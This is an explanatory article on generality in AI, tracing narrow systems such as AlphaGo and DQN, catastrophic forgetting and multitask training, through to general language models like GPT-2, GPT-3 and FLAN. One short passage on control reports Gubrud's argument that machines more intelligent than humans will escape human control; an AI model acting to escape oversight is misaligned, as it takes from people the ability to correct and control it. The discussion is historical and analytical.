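# Generality in AI: from systems built for one task to single systems that perform many

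## What "narrow" and "general" mean, and where the distinction came from

Generality in artificial intelligence (AI) is the range of tasks a system can perform competently. A narrow system performs only one task or a small family of tasks, while a general system performs many. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, but it could do nothing except play Go. GPT-6 Astra, a single model that OpenAI released in September 2026, fills in forms on screen, updates customer records, does research, creates websites, analyses data, and installs and tests software, according to InfoQ (2026). OpenAI's rival Anthropic also builds general systems. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model, released with two levels of safeguards, that handles coding, office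 work, and mathematical and scientific reasoning.

A task is a kind of problem with its own inputs, outputs and standard of success. In Go, the input is a board position, the output is a move, and the standard is winning. In French-to-English translation, the input is a French sentence, the output is an English one, and the standard is whether the two sentences mean the same thing.

Generality differs from capability, which is the difficulty of the tasks a system can do. AlphaGo was very capable but had almost no generality. A chatbot that gave passable but not good answers about law, cooking and algebra would be general without being very capable.

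### How a trained system works

AlphaGo and GPT-6 Astra both rely on neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. The input enters as numbers, which might stand for the stones on a board or the words in a sentence. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own set of weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The last layer produces the output, such as a score for each possible move or a probability for each possible next word. The weights hold what the network has learned. Large models have many billions of them, far too many for anyone to choose by hand.

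Training finds the weights. It usually begins with random ones. The training program runs the network on an example and measures how far the output falls from the desired one, as a single number called the loss, L. It then works out how L would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight w a small step in the direction that lowers L:

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this update over very many examples. Developers then usually stop changing the weights and put the network to use.

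In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives rewards instead of copying correct answers. Training makes the actions that earned reward more likely. For Go, the reward can be as simple as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

An agent is a system that takes a sequence of actions towards a goal and observes the results as it goes. Its autonomy is how much it does without a person approving or directing each step. A system can have either autonomy or generality without the other. A chess program that plays whole games unattended is narrow but fully autonomous within chess, while a chatbot that only answers questions may be very general but do nothing on its own.

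Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. According to InfoQ, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, compared with 65.7% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Three abilities that share the name "generalisation"

In machine learning, generalising has traditionally meant handling new examples of the same task. A network that has learned to recognise skin cancer from ten thousand photographs is useful only if it classifies the next patient's photograph correctly. Developers check this by withholding some photographs from training and scoring the network on them. AlphaGo generalised extremely well by this standard, since most games of Go soon reach positions that nobody has played before.

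People also call a system general when it performs many tasks that were all part of its training. One network might translate French, label photographs and play a video game because it was trained on all three. Its competence is broad, but that doesn't show that it could perform a task it wasn't trained on.

The most demanding ability is to perform tasks that the training did not include. A system can learn a new task through further training, which changes its weights, or through in-context learning, which uses instructions or examples in its input without changing its weights.

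Claims about unfamiliar tasks are hard to verify because the tester has to know what was in the training text, which for a large model may include much of the public internet. A system that has already seen the answers, or a strategy for finding them, can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI systems with people, recommends private test tasks for this reason.

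Tasks are also hard to count because researchers have no agreed way of dividing them. Writing a program in an obscure language could be a new task or just a new example of programming, depending on how finely one divides tasks.

### General methods and general systems

A general training method can produce systems that are each narrow. AlphaZero, which DeepMind built after AlphaGo, learned Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by one procedure. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the weights that played chess were no use for Go. So a developer's claim that an approach works on dozens of problems could mean either that one set of weights solved them all or that each problem had its own set.

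The boundary of a system is not always obvious, either. A model in use sits inside a harness, the software that feeds it inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Burnell and colleagues would test the model and harness together, since developers often do not disclose how the parts work and the parts may not separate cleanly. They concede that this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

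### The General Problem Solver and its successors

Generality was an early ambition of AI research. In August 1971, John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named the field, drafted a lecture titled *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*. He contrasted programs for particular activities, such as playing chess or proving theorems, with a general artificial intelligence that could tackle any problem a human can. He credited Alan Turing with proposing in 1950 that researchers use stored-program computers, which can run any program, instead of special-purpose machines. This made the hardware general but left open whether a single program could be general too.

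The best-known early attempt at such a program was the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell, Shaw and Simon described in *Report on a general problem-solving program* (1959). GPS treated a problem as turning one expression into another using permitted rules. It compared the current expression with the target, picked out a difference, and looked for a rule that would reduce it. If the rule did not yet apply, GPS set a subgoal of making it apply.

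Suppose the starting expression is "R and (if not-P then Q)" and the target is "(Q or P) and R". One difference is the position of R, which a rule for swapping the two halves of an "and" corrects. Another is that the remaining half contains an "if" where the target has an "or", so a second rule rewrites "if not-P then Q" as "P or Q". A final swap gives "Q or P". The procedure isn't specific to logic, so the same program could work on another kind of problem if it were given different expressions, rules and a list of which rules reduce which differences.

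McCarthy never published the lecture, but he returned to its subject in 1986, and Communications of the ACM printed the result, *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, in 1987. He wrote that GPS had failed as a general problem solver because most problems do not take the form of transforming expressions, and because rules for transforming expressions cannot easily hold most of the knowledge that problem solving needs. He also credited GPS as the first system to separate the machinery of goals and subgoals from any particular subject. Newell spent much of his later career on the inflexibility of GPS and its relatives, and in his last decade worked on a successor called Soar, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997).

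Meanwhile, mainstream researchers in the 1970s and 1980s turned to specific domains and special-purpose solutions, partly because general systems had proved so difficult (Wang, *Artificial General Intelligence*, 2007). Many built expert systems, programs that apply rules written down with the help of human specialists. These were also narrow products of a general method. McCarthy pointed out that the same mechanism for chaining rules together could serve any subject if the rules were changed. But a programmer had to supply the rules, and most of these programs could not add any of their own.

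MYCIN, a medical expert system, shows how little a program of this kind could do outside its purpose. It had many rules for inferring from symptoms and laboratory results which bacterium was making a patient ill, but it could not express that bacteria are organisms that grow inside the body, or represent anything that happens over time. McCarthy's second example was about canning food. A container is sterile if it is sealed and every bacterium in it is dead. A typical rule-based program could apply that definition only to bacteria it could list one at a time, so it could not work out that heating a sealed can would kill them all at once.

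McCarthy thought the missing ingredient was common sense, a store of everyday facts written in a form that any program could consult for any purpose. But everyday facts have countless exceptions. Birds can fly, but penguins, dead birds, and birds whose feet are set in concrete cannot. Researchers had by then devised logics in which a rule holds unless something abnormal is known. McCarthy considered them a real advance, but he still found the general store of facts elusive and called the problem of generality "almost as unsolved as ever". He also said he might be discouraged from continuing with logic if people using other approaches were having significant success in achieving generality. The general models of 2026 do come from another approach. Their everyday knowledge is stored in weights adjusted by training rather than in axioms written by people.

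### Where the terms "AGI" and "narrow AI" came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. Gubrud argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an arms race too fast for governments to manage. He defined AGI as systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can learn and apply general knowledge, and could take over at almost any point where "industrial or military operations" would otherwise require a human mind. He added that such systems need not be conscious. Gubrud was interested in replacing people in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle, but Burnell and colleagues quote his definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it sound more like a theory of mind.

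The term did not spread from there. A few years later, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and wanted a better title than "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates the suggestion to "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, while Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date it to 2001. Neither Goertzel nor Legg knew of Gubrud's paper at the time. Wang writes that many researchers who adopted the name saw AGI as the original aim of AI, with a letter added to distinguish it from the problem-specific work that "AI" had come to mean.

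The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil had already paired "narrow AI" with "strong AI", his term for roughly what Goertzel came to call AGI. Goertzel disliked the pairing because the natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", which seemed an unfair word for a system like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion. He also objected that "strong AI" already had a meaning in philosophy.

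*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) distinguishes "weak AI" from "strong AI". For the philosopher John Searle, weak AI was the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, and strong AI was the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind and understands. Neither term referred to the number of tasks a system performs. Searle argued against strong AI with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols. He does this so skilfully that outsiders take his replies for a native speaker's, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle's main target was a narrow system, a program that answered questions about short stories, but if his argument works, it applies equally to a program that can perform any task. Many writers now use "weak AI" and "narrow AI" as synonyms, which makes it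 easy to mistake a claim about breadth for a claim about consciousness.

### What people still dispute

Nobody in this history wanted a system that could do everything, and Goertzel says that no real intelligence will ever be totally general. Researchers still disagree about what generality is. Wang describes one reading in which a general system can solve the problems that humans can solve, which favours large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Wang and Goertzel's own description in 2007 was the potential to solve any problem in any domain, "given proper experience". A model that performs thousands of jobs but learns poorly from experience could count as general when judged by what it can already do, but not by what it can learn.

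The disagreement affects how people judge current systems. Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* had the phrase "Now in the AGI era" in its headline. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that some well-known computer scientists had already argued that language models amount to AGI. Wang regards all such announcements as personal opinions as long as researchers lack a shared definition.

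People also disagree about whether generality is desirable. One standing objection to AGI research is that special-purpose systems do their own jobs better, and a hospital that needs help reading scans may have no use for a system that can also write poetry. On the other side, McCarthy complained that a small addition to what a narrow program is meant to do often requires a complete rewrite.

Control is another concern. Gubrud foresaw a war machine that commanders could order into action "without delay or resistance", because it would no longer include people who might tire, make mistakes or refuse. He also reported the argument that machines more intelligent than humans will inevitably escape human control, but he found it even more frightening that such machines might serve warring states. According to Wang, most AGI researchers expect their work to benefit humanity. Researchers remain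 divided on how much of the danger comes from generality itself and how much from allowing a system to act without approval.

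## Why the AI systems of the mid-2010s could each do only one thing

By 2015 AI researchers had learning methods that worked on dozens of problems, but each problem still needed its own network. This was partly because developers gave each network inputs and outputs that suited one task, trained it on a single reward, and started it from random weights. A deeper difficulty was that when researchers tried to train one network on several tasks, learning one task often worsened its performance on another.

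### One method and 49 networks

The Atari 2600 is a home games console from the late 1970s. Its games range from boxing to car racing, but all produce a picture and a score and use the same joystick, so they are a convenient test of learning programs. In February 2015, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, described the deep Q-network (DQN), a DeepMind program that learned 49 of these games.

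DQN's network takes in the last four frames of the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs one number for each joystick action the game allows. This number, Q(s, a), estimates the total reward the player will collect by taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for slightly less because each step of delay multiplies them by a factor γ, which DeepMind set at 0.99. The program usually takes the action with the highest Q, but sometimes moves at random to try something new.

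The network starts with no idea of the right values for Q, so training builds them up from experience. Suppose action a in situation s earns reward r and leads to situation s′. The training program then computes a target:

y = r + γ × (the highest Q available in s′)

and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss (y − Q(s, a))². If moving the paddle left earns nothing at once but puts it under a ball that is worth 1 point to return, the target for moving left is 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. Over many repetitions, the value of a reward spreads back to the earlier actions that made it possible.

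DQN also stored its last million frames of play and trained on random samples from them, a technique called experience replay. Without it, a player that kept moving left would train mostly on scenes from the left side of the screen. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that performance deteriorated severely when the team switched replay off.

DQN beat earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. On 29 games it scored above 75% on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a professional games tester's score. DeepMind chose the training settings through informal trials on five games and then used them unchanged on all 49, which is good evidence that the method was general.

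Mnih and colleagues trained a separate DQN network for each Atari game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reports that training a network of this kind took about a week on one graphics processor. A network trained for one game could not play another well, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). So when the DeepMind team called DQN the first artificial agent able to learn to excel at a diverse array of tasks, "agent" referred to the training procedure, not to a single set of weights.

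### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

AlphaGo's training was tied to Go from the start. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network to predict human players' moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. Its predictions were correct 57% of the time. They then improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself, and trained another network to estimate who would win from a given position. During a match, AlphaGo searched through possible sequences of moves, using the networks to find promising moves and evaluate the positions it reached.

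AlphaGo also used the symmetry of the Go board. Rotating or mirroring a position does not change the problem, so each position could supply eight training examples. This does not work in chess, because pawns move only forwards.

AlphaZero removed the human games and the symmetry trick. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it only the rules of each game and random starting weights. Its network looks at a position and produces a set of move probabilities, p, and an expected result, v. The program plays itself, using search to choose moves, and then adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

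loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c × (sum of squared weights)

Here z is the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and the first term trains the network to predict it. The middle term, summed over the possible moves, trains the network to match its move probabilities p to π, the move probabilities produced by the search. The last term, scaled by a constant c, penalizes large weights. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone because it looks ahead, so training the network to match it improves the network, which in turn improves later searches.

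DeepMind trained separate AlphaZero networks for chess, shogi and Go, each from random weights, even though it used nearly identical settings for all three games. It adjusted only the amount of random exploration to suit the number of legal moves. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, the shogi program Elmo in less than two, and the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol after eight. These times are short partly because 5,000 specialised chips were generating practice games.

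### Fixed formats, a single reward and a blank start

AlphaGo's network accepted a 19 by 19 board and returned probabilities for placing a stone on it. It could not take an English sentence as input, and none of its outputs could represent castling in chess. The Atari networks were less constrained, because every game supplied a picture of the same size. The number of outputs varied from 4 to 18, but a developer could give every network all 18 joystick actions, and later experimenters did. The fixed format explains why AlphaGo could not play chess, but not why a network trained on the Atari game Pong could not play Breakout.

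The single reward limited these systems more. Training can teach a network to prefer one outcome to another only if the reward differs between them. A network that had learned to maximise the score in Breakout had no input through which a person could give it another goal, so changing the goal required a new reward and more training. When DeepMind trained DQN, it counted every gain in score as 1 and every loss as −1 so that the same settings would suit games with very different scoring. As a result, DQN couldn't distinguish a large reward from a small one.

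Each network also began with random weights. Pong and Breakout both involve bouncing a ball off a paddle, but the Breakout network could not use anything the Pong network had learned. Kumaran and Hassabis treated learning without prior knowledge as part of the challenge, noting that a person playing Breakout for the first time already knows how to bounce a ball off a wall. DQN trained on about 38 days' worth of play for each game.

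A finished Pong network usually lost its ability to play Pong when it was trained further on Breakout. This obvious alternative would give the network a head start on Breakout, but it usually didn't produce one network that could play both games.

### Catastrophic forgetting

When a network learns task A and then trains only on task B, it tends to abruptly lose its ability to do task A. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the late 1980s. It happens because the update rule lowers the loss only on the current examples, so training changes weights that task A depends on if doing so helps with task B.

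A network with only two weights shows how learning a second task can damage performance on the first. Let its output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs and both weights start at 0. In task A, the input is always (1, 0) and the correct output is 3. Only w₁ affects the output, so training raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 0. The network is then trained on task B, where the input is (1, 1) and the correct output is 1. It initially outputs 3 + 0 = 3, which is 2 too high. Because both inputs are 1, training lowers both weights equally, until w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The output for task B is now correct, since 2 − 1 = 1, but the output for task A has fallen from 3 to 2.

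The network would have performed both tasks perfectly with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −2. Training did not find this solution because the loss for task B did not account for the first task's dependence on w₁.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, tried to supply that information. Large networks have many settings of their weights that perform equally well, so the DeepMind team expected that a good solution for task B would often lie close to the existing solution for task A. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), adds a penalty for moving the weights that task A depends on:

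L(w) = L_B(w) + Σᵢ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (wᵢ − w*ᵢ)²

L_B(w) is the ordinary loss on task B. w*ᵢ is the value of weight i at the end of training on task A, so (wᵢ − w*ᵢ)² grows as the weight moves away from that value. Fᵢ measures how much task A depends on the weight, and is large when a small change to the weight would sharply worsen performance on A. The constant λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The penalty acts like springs holding the weights in place, with stiffer springs on the more important weights.

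In the two-weight example, F₁ is positive and F₂ is zero. The penalty holds w₁ at 3 and leaves w₂ free to move to −2, so the network learns task B and can still do task A. If both weights were penalized equally, the network would get both tasks wrong. With (wᵢ − w*ᵢ)² as each penalty term and squared error as the loss on task B, training would settle at about w₁ = 2.33 and w₂ = −0.67. The network would then give 2.33 on task A instead of 3, and 1.67 on task B instead of 1.

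The formula comes from probability theory. A probability distribution describes which values of the weights are plausible after task A, and it then serves as the starting assumption for task B. This distribution is too complicated to compute exactly, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues replaced it with a bell curve for each weight, centred on w*ᵢ and narrower where Fᵢ is larger. Fᵢ is an entry from the Fisher information, a standard statistical quantity, and a program can calculate it with little computation from the derivatives used in training.

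The first tests of EWC used handwritten digits. Each new task used the same images with the pixels shuffled in a new fixed order, so every task was equally hard but needed a different solution. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Holding every weight equally close to its old value protected the first task better but prevented the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned a long series of tasks with only a modest rise in errors. When two tasks were very different, it used largely separate weights in its early layers but still shared those near the output, where both tasks needed the same ten digit labels. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025) repeated the shuffled-digit test, also used rotated digits, and confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting but makes learning new tasks slightly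 less efficient.

In a harder test, the DeepMind team randomly chose ten Atari games that DQN could play at human level and trained one network on them in turn, returning to each game several times. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, for a maximum total of 10. With ordinary training, the total stayed below 1 because the network never retained its skill at more than one game. With EWC, the network learned several games but did not match ten separate DQNs.

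The EWC player also benefited from a larger network than plain DQN's, with about four times as many weights, including a few reserved for each game, and from a separate component that identified the game on the screen. The researchers suspected that its remaining weakness came from inaccurate estimates of Fᵢ. Adding random noise to weights estimated to be irrelevant still hurt performance, so EWC was probably protecting some important weights too weakly.

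### Interference between tasks trained together

Mixing the tasks during training avoids this kind of forgetting. If every batch contains examples from both task A and task B, the updates take both into account. But the developer must then keep the data for every task available, and researchers at the time hoped for systems that could learn new tasks one after another, as people do. The tasks also compete for the same weights, and some may influence those weights far more than others.

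Suppose one network learns to predict the rewards in two games, and a good play earns 1 point in the first game and 1,000 in the second. Both predictions start at 0, so the errors are 1 and 1,000. The size of an update is proportional to the error. Now consider a shared weight that affects both predictions equally, but must increase to improve the first and decrease to improve the second. With step size η, the first game's update raises the weight by η and the second's lowers it by 1,000η. The net decrease is 999η, almost the same as if the network were training on the second game alone. A smaller step size doesn't help, because it shrinks both updates in the same proportion.

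Counting every reward as 1 or −1, as DQN did, fixes this example but changes the goal. In a game with only positive rewards, the network learns to collect as many as possible regardless of size, so it may pass up a rare reward of 1,000 points for a series of small ones. The fix is also incomplete, because a game that gives a reward every second still produces much larger totals than one that gives a reward every minute.

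Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) used this kind of clipping when they trained a single network on 57 Atari games at once. Their DeepMind system, IMPALA, runs many copies of the player in parallel and sends their experience to a central program that updates the weights. This made it fast enough to process 11.4 billion frames, or 200 million for each game. The network did not receive the name of the game and had to work from the picture.

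The single agent's median score across the 57 games was 59.7%, on a scale where 100% is human level. Its mean was much higher, at 176.9%, because a few games allow scores many times the human one. The same kind of network trained separately on each game reached a mean of 957.6%. Extreme scores exaggerate the gap between the two means, but it was still large. IMPALA had shown that one set of weights could learn to play all 57 games, though with much less skill than a separate network for each.

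Sharing did help in the same experiments when Espeholt and colleagues trained IMPALA on 30 tasks set in a three-dimensional world, such as finding a way through a maze, following written instructions and playing laser tag. The single agent averaged 46.5% of human level, with each task capped at 100%, while separate specialists averaged 44.5%. Adjusting the single agent's settings automatically during training raised its average to 49.4%, although the specialists were trained without this adjustment. The 30 tasks share a first-person view and the same physics, so a skill learned in one is more likely to be useful in another than it is among Atari games, which have little in common beyond the joystick.

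Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, attacked the problem of unequal rewards directly. For each game i, their method, PopArt, keeps a running average μᵢ of the returns, meaning the totals of future reward, and a running measure σᵢ of how widely they vary. It then trains the network on a rescaled return:

(G − μᵢ) / σᵢ

where G is the original return. Imagine that the return in the 1-point game is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Its average is 0.5 and its spread is 0.5, so the rescaled returns are −1 and +1. In the 1,000-point game the average and the spread are both 500, and the rescaled returns are again −1 and +1. The two games now push on the shared weights with similar force. They may still push in opposite directions, but neither drowns out the other.

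The averages change as the player improves, which creates a complication. In Hessel and colleagues' tests, the average return in the game Crazy Climber rose above 2,500, while in Bowling it never passed 15. If the program simply switched to a new average, the network's predictions of the real score would jump even though it had learned nothing. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the network's last layer at the same moment. When the average and spread change from μ and σ to μ′ and σ′, the weights w and the constant b in that layer become

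w′ = (σ/σ′) × w and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

so that the prediction, converted back into points, stays exactly the same.

PopArt raised the single IMPALA agent's median from 59.7% to 110.7%. The team believed it was the first single agent to pass the human median on all 57 games taken together. It trained on as many frames as 57 separate DQNs would have and performed better than they did. When the researchers used the real scores instead of clipping them, ordinary IMPALA's median fell to 0.3%, which means it learned practically nothing on at least half the games, while PopArt's stayed above 100%. PopArt also gives the network a separate prediction for each game, but this extra capacity did not explain the gain, since an agent with separate predictions and no rescaling did slightly worse than ordinary IMPALA. Much of the apparent limit on how many games one network could learn therefore came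 from how training balanced them. However, a median of 110.7% guarantees human-level scores on only about half the games, so the agent could still have played many of the others poorly.

### Interference inside a single game

Two years later, *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) reported the same problem in networks trained on a single game. It studied agents whose scores had stopped improving. In Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores rooms and collects keys, the agent got stuck at about 6,600 points. Neither more training nor a larger network helped. The agent had stored experience from beyond that point, so the obstacle was not a failure to explore.

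The researchers made a second agent that began every game at the position where the first had got stuck. It had its own weights, so its learning could not disturb the skills the first agent had used to get there. The pair reached a maximum of 14,500 points. Across the full set of Atari games, the same procedure with a standard agent raised the median score by 25%. Training one agent for twice as long raised it by only 3.3%, and doubling the size of its network raised it by 7.4%.

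The team also measured the interference directly, by dividing each game into stretches by score. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five stretches made the network's predictions worse in all the others. Breakout also showed a good deal of interference, even though it looks like one simple task throughout. But in Pong, training on one stretch generally improved the predictions elsewhere. Interference therefore depends on whether the situations require compatible changes to the weights, not on whether people regard them as one task or several, so it can occur even in a system built for one task.

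### What researchers wanted instead

While these experiments were going on, OpenAI was already explicitly aiming to build one agent for many tasks. In June 2016, six months after its launch, it published a list of technical goals signed by Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk (OpenAI, 2016). They planned to measure progress by how well an agent could achieve "its user's intended goal in a wide range of environments", including games, robotics and language tasks. The environments would share one format for inputs and actions so that a single agent could run in all of them. The other goals were a household robot, an agent that could carry out complex spoken or written requests and ask about unclear ones, and a single agent able to solve a wide variety of games. They wrote that existing ideas would not be enough to reach their long-term goal.

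In December 2016, OpenAI released Universe, a software platform for training such an agent. It let a program use about a thousand games, websites and other applications as a person would, by looking at the pixels on the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. OpenAI hoped that an agent with experience of many of these environments would quickly master unfamiliar ones. Universe dealt with the problem of incompatible formats, since anything that runs on a computer can be used through a screen, a keyboard and a mouse. It did not by itself solve forgetting or interference, or give the agent any knowledge to start from.

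The lack of starting knowledge was central to a critique from cognitive science. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) compared DQN with a professional human tester on the Atari game Frostbite. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and must reach it before time runs out, while avoiding hazards such as bears. The tester had practised for about two hours. DQN had trained on 924 hours of play and scored less than 10% of the human level. Improved versions later reached 83% and 96%, but they also learned slowly. After two hours, one of them was still below 3.5%, compared with about 1.5% for random play.

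Two of the critics watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube, then tried the game themselves. Each matched or beat the professional's average within 20 minutes of practice. The trial was informal, with two motivated players, so the exact times mean little, but a difference of hundreds of hours would remain even if they were somewhat off.

The critics also objected that DQN would have needed retraining for each new goal. A person who has learned Frostbite can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, collect as many fish as possible, or beat a friend by only a little to avoid embarrassing them. Changing the colours of the objects, they argued, would also ruin DQN's play. In their view, people learn a model of how the game works and can use it for any purpose, whereas DQN had learned which actions led to points.

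One reviewer of the paper objected that the comparison was unfair because human players bring years of experience to a new game while DQN starts from nothing, so they are not really solving the same problem. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point, since people never start from scratch and a machine meant to learn as they do should not have to either. They wanted machines to have a basic grasp of physical objects and people's goals, to build models of cause and effect, and to reuse parts of old knowledge in new combinations. They left open how much of this developers should build in and how much a machine could learn from earlier tasks. Later general models got most of their starting knowledge by learning to predict text.

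## How one model came to perform many tasks

The general models of the 2020s started as language models, networks that learn to predict the next word of a text. People use text for so many kinds of task that a network trained on enough of it learns to translate, add and answer questions without separate training for each. Developers later extended the approach to images, robot movements and computer screens, and added reinforcement learning. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that training a model on one subject can improve or worsen its performance on others.

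### Next-word prediction as training on many tasks

A system that performs many tasks needs some indication of which one to do, since the same English sentence could call for a translation, a summary or a reply. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) wrote that such a system should estimate p(output | input, task), the probability of an output given both the input and the task, rather than p(output | input). Some earlier systems had a separate component for each task, but the OpenAI team specified the task in words. For example, the instruction "translate to French", an English sentence and its French translation can be written as a single string of text, as can a document, a question and an answer.

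Ordinary writing contains many strings like these. Here are three fragments with the next word missing:

- "I hate the word 'perfume,'" Burr says. "It's somewhat better in French: '___
- Tickets cost 12 dollars each, so the four of them paid ___
- The river that flows through Rome is the ___

The perfume fragment comes from the training text of GPT-2, which Radford and colleagues built. Predicting the fragment's missing word, "parfum", requires some French. Completing the ticket fragment requires multiplication, and completing the one about Rome requires knowing a fact.

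A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. At each position in the text, the loss is

loss = −log p(actual next token | earlier tokens)

and training lowers the total over all positions. Suppose "parfum" is a single token. If the model gives it a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6 (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.5, the loss is only 0.7. A model that knows no French can do a little better by guessing any French-looking word, but it needs to translate to do much better.

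This method avoids several problems that kept the Atari and Go systems narrow. Every task has the same input and output format, and each batch of text mixes many tasks, so the network does not learn one and then overwrite it with the next. The tasks also have comparable effects on the weights. The network gives each token a raw score before converting the scores into probabilities, and the derivative of the loss with respect to each score always lies between −1 and 1. A task therefore cannot dominate just because its rewards are larger, the problem PopArt addressed. Tasks that are common in the text can still dominate rare ones.

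Radford and colleagues also argued that a model that predicted text perfectly would perform the tasks in that text perfectly. Training on labelled translations into French, for example, uses the ordinary prediction loss but computes it only on the French part of each string. Weights that predict every token as well as possible must therefore predict the French tokens as well as possible. But no real network is perfect, and in the team's preliminary experiments, learning this way was much slower than learning from labelled examples.

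### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In 2019, Radford and colleagues described existing AI systems as "narrow experts rather than competent generalists" and suspected that training on a single task was a major reason. The two most ambitious attempts at multitask training in language had combined only 10 and 17 pairs of datasets and training objectives, and creating thousands more by hand seemed impractical. The team instead collected about 8 million web documents by following links that Reddit users had rated well, and trained GPT-2, a network with 1.5 billion weights, to predict this text.

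GPT-2 could attempt many tasks but was bad at most of them. On questions about a passage, it scored 55 on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answers, compared with 89 for people. That score matched or beat three of four older systems that had trained on more than 127,000 example questions. Given a news article followed by "TL;DR:", GPT-2 produced a summary, but its summaries scored barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. Without that cue the score fell by 6.4 points, which showed that the wording of the input was selecting the task. GPT-2 answered only 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, while specialised systems that could look up documents answered 30% to 50%.

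Translation was more surprising, because the team had removed non-English pages from the training data. About 10 megabytes of French remained, mostly in fragments like the one about perfume. GPT-2 scored 11.5 when translating French to English on BLEU, a 100-point measure of similarity to human translations. The best system that had also learned without paired translations scored 33.5.

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, studied its in-context learning. A user writes some solved examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the text. A model can learn this skill from predicting text because documents often repeat a pattern, as lists and tables do, and a model that works out the pattern from the earlier items can predict the later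 ones.

GPT-3 scored 85 on the reading comprehension test where GPT-2 had scored 55. On a trivia test, it answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples and 71.2% with several. The second score equalled or beat that of every fine-tuned system that also had to answer without looking anything up. With examples, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers perfectly, but accuracy fell to 80% for three digits, about 25% for four and under 10% for five. A version with 13 billion weights got only about half the two-digit sums right. On some tests, such as judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did little better than chance.

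### Learning to follow instructions

GPT-3 often needed examples because a bare instruction did not look much like the text it had trained on. Instruction tuning fixes this by fine-tuning a language model on many tasks, each phrased as a request.

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) at Google tested whether a model trained to follow instructions for some kinds of task could also follow them for other kinds. They rewrote 62 datasets as instructions, with ten wordings for each, and sorted the datasets into 12 kinds of task, such as translation and sentiment analysis. To test one kind, they fine-tuned a model with 137 billion weights on the other kinds. The resulting model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither was given examples in the prompt, although the team chose FLAN's best wording for each dataset using separate practice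 questions.

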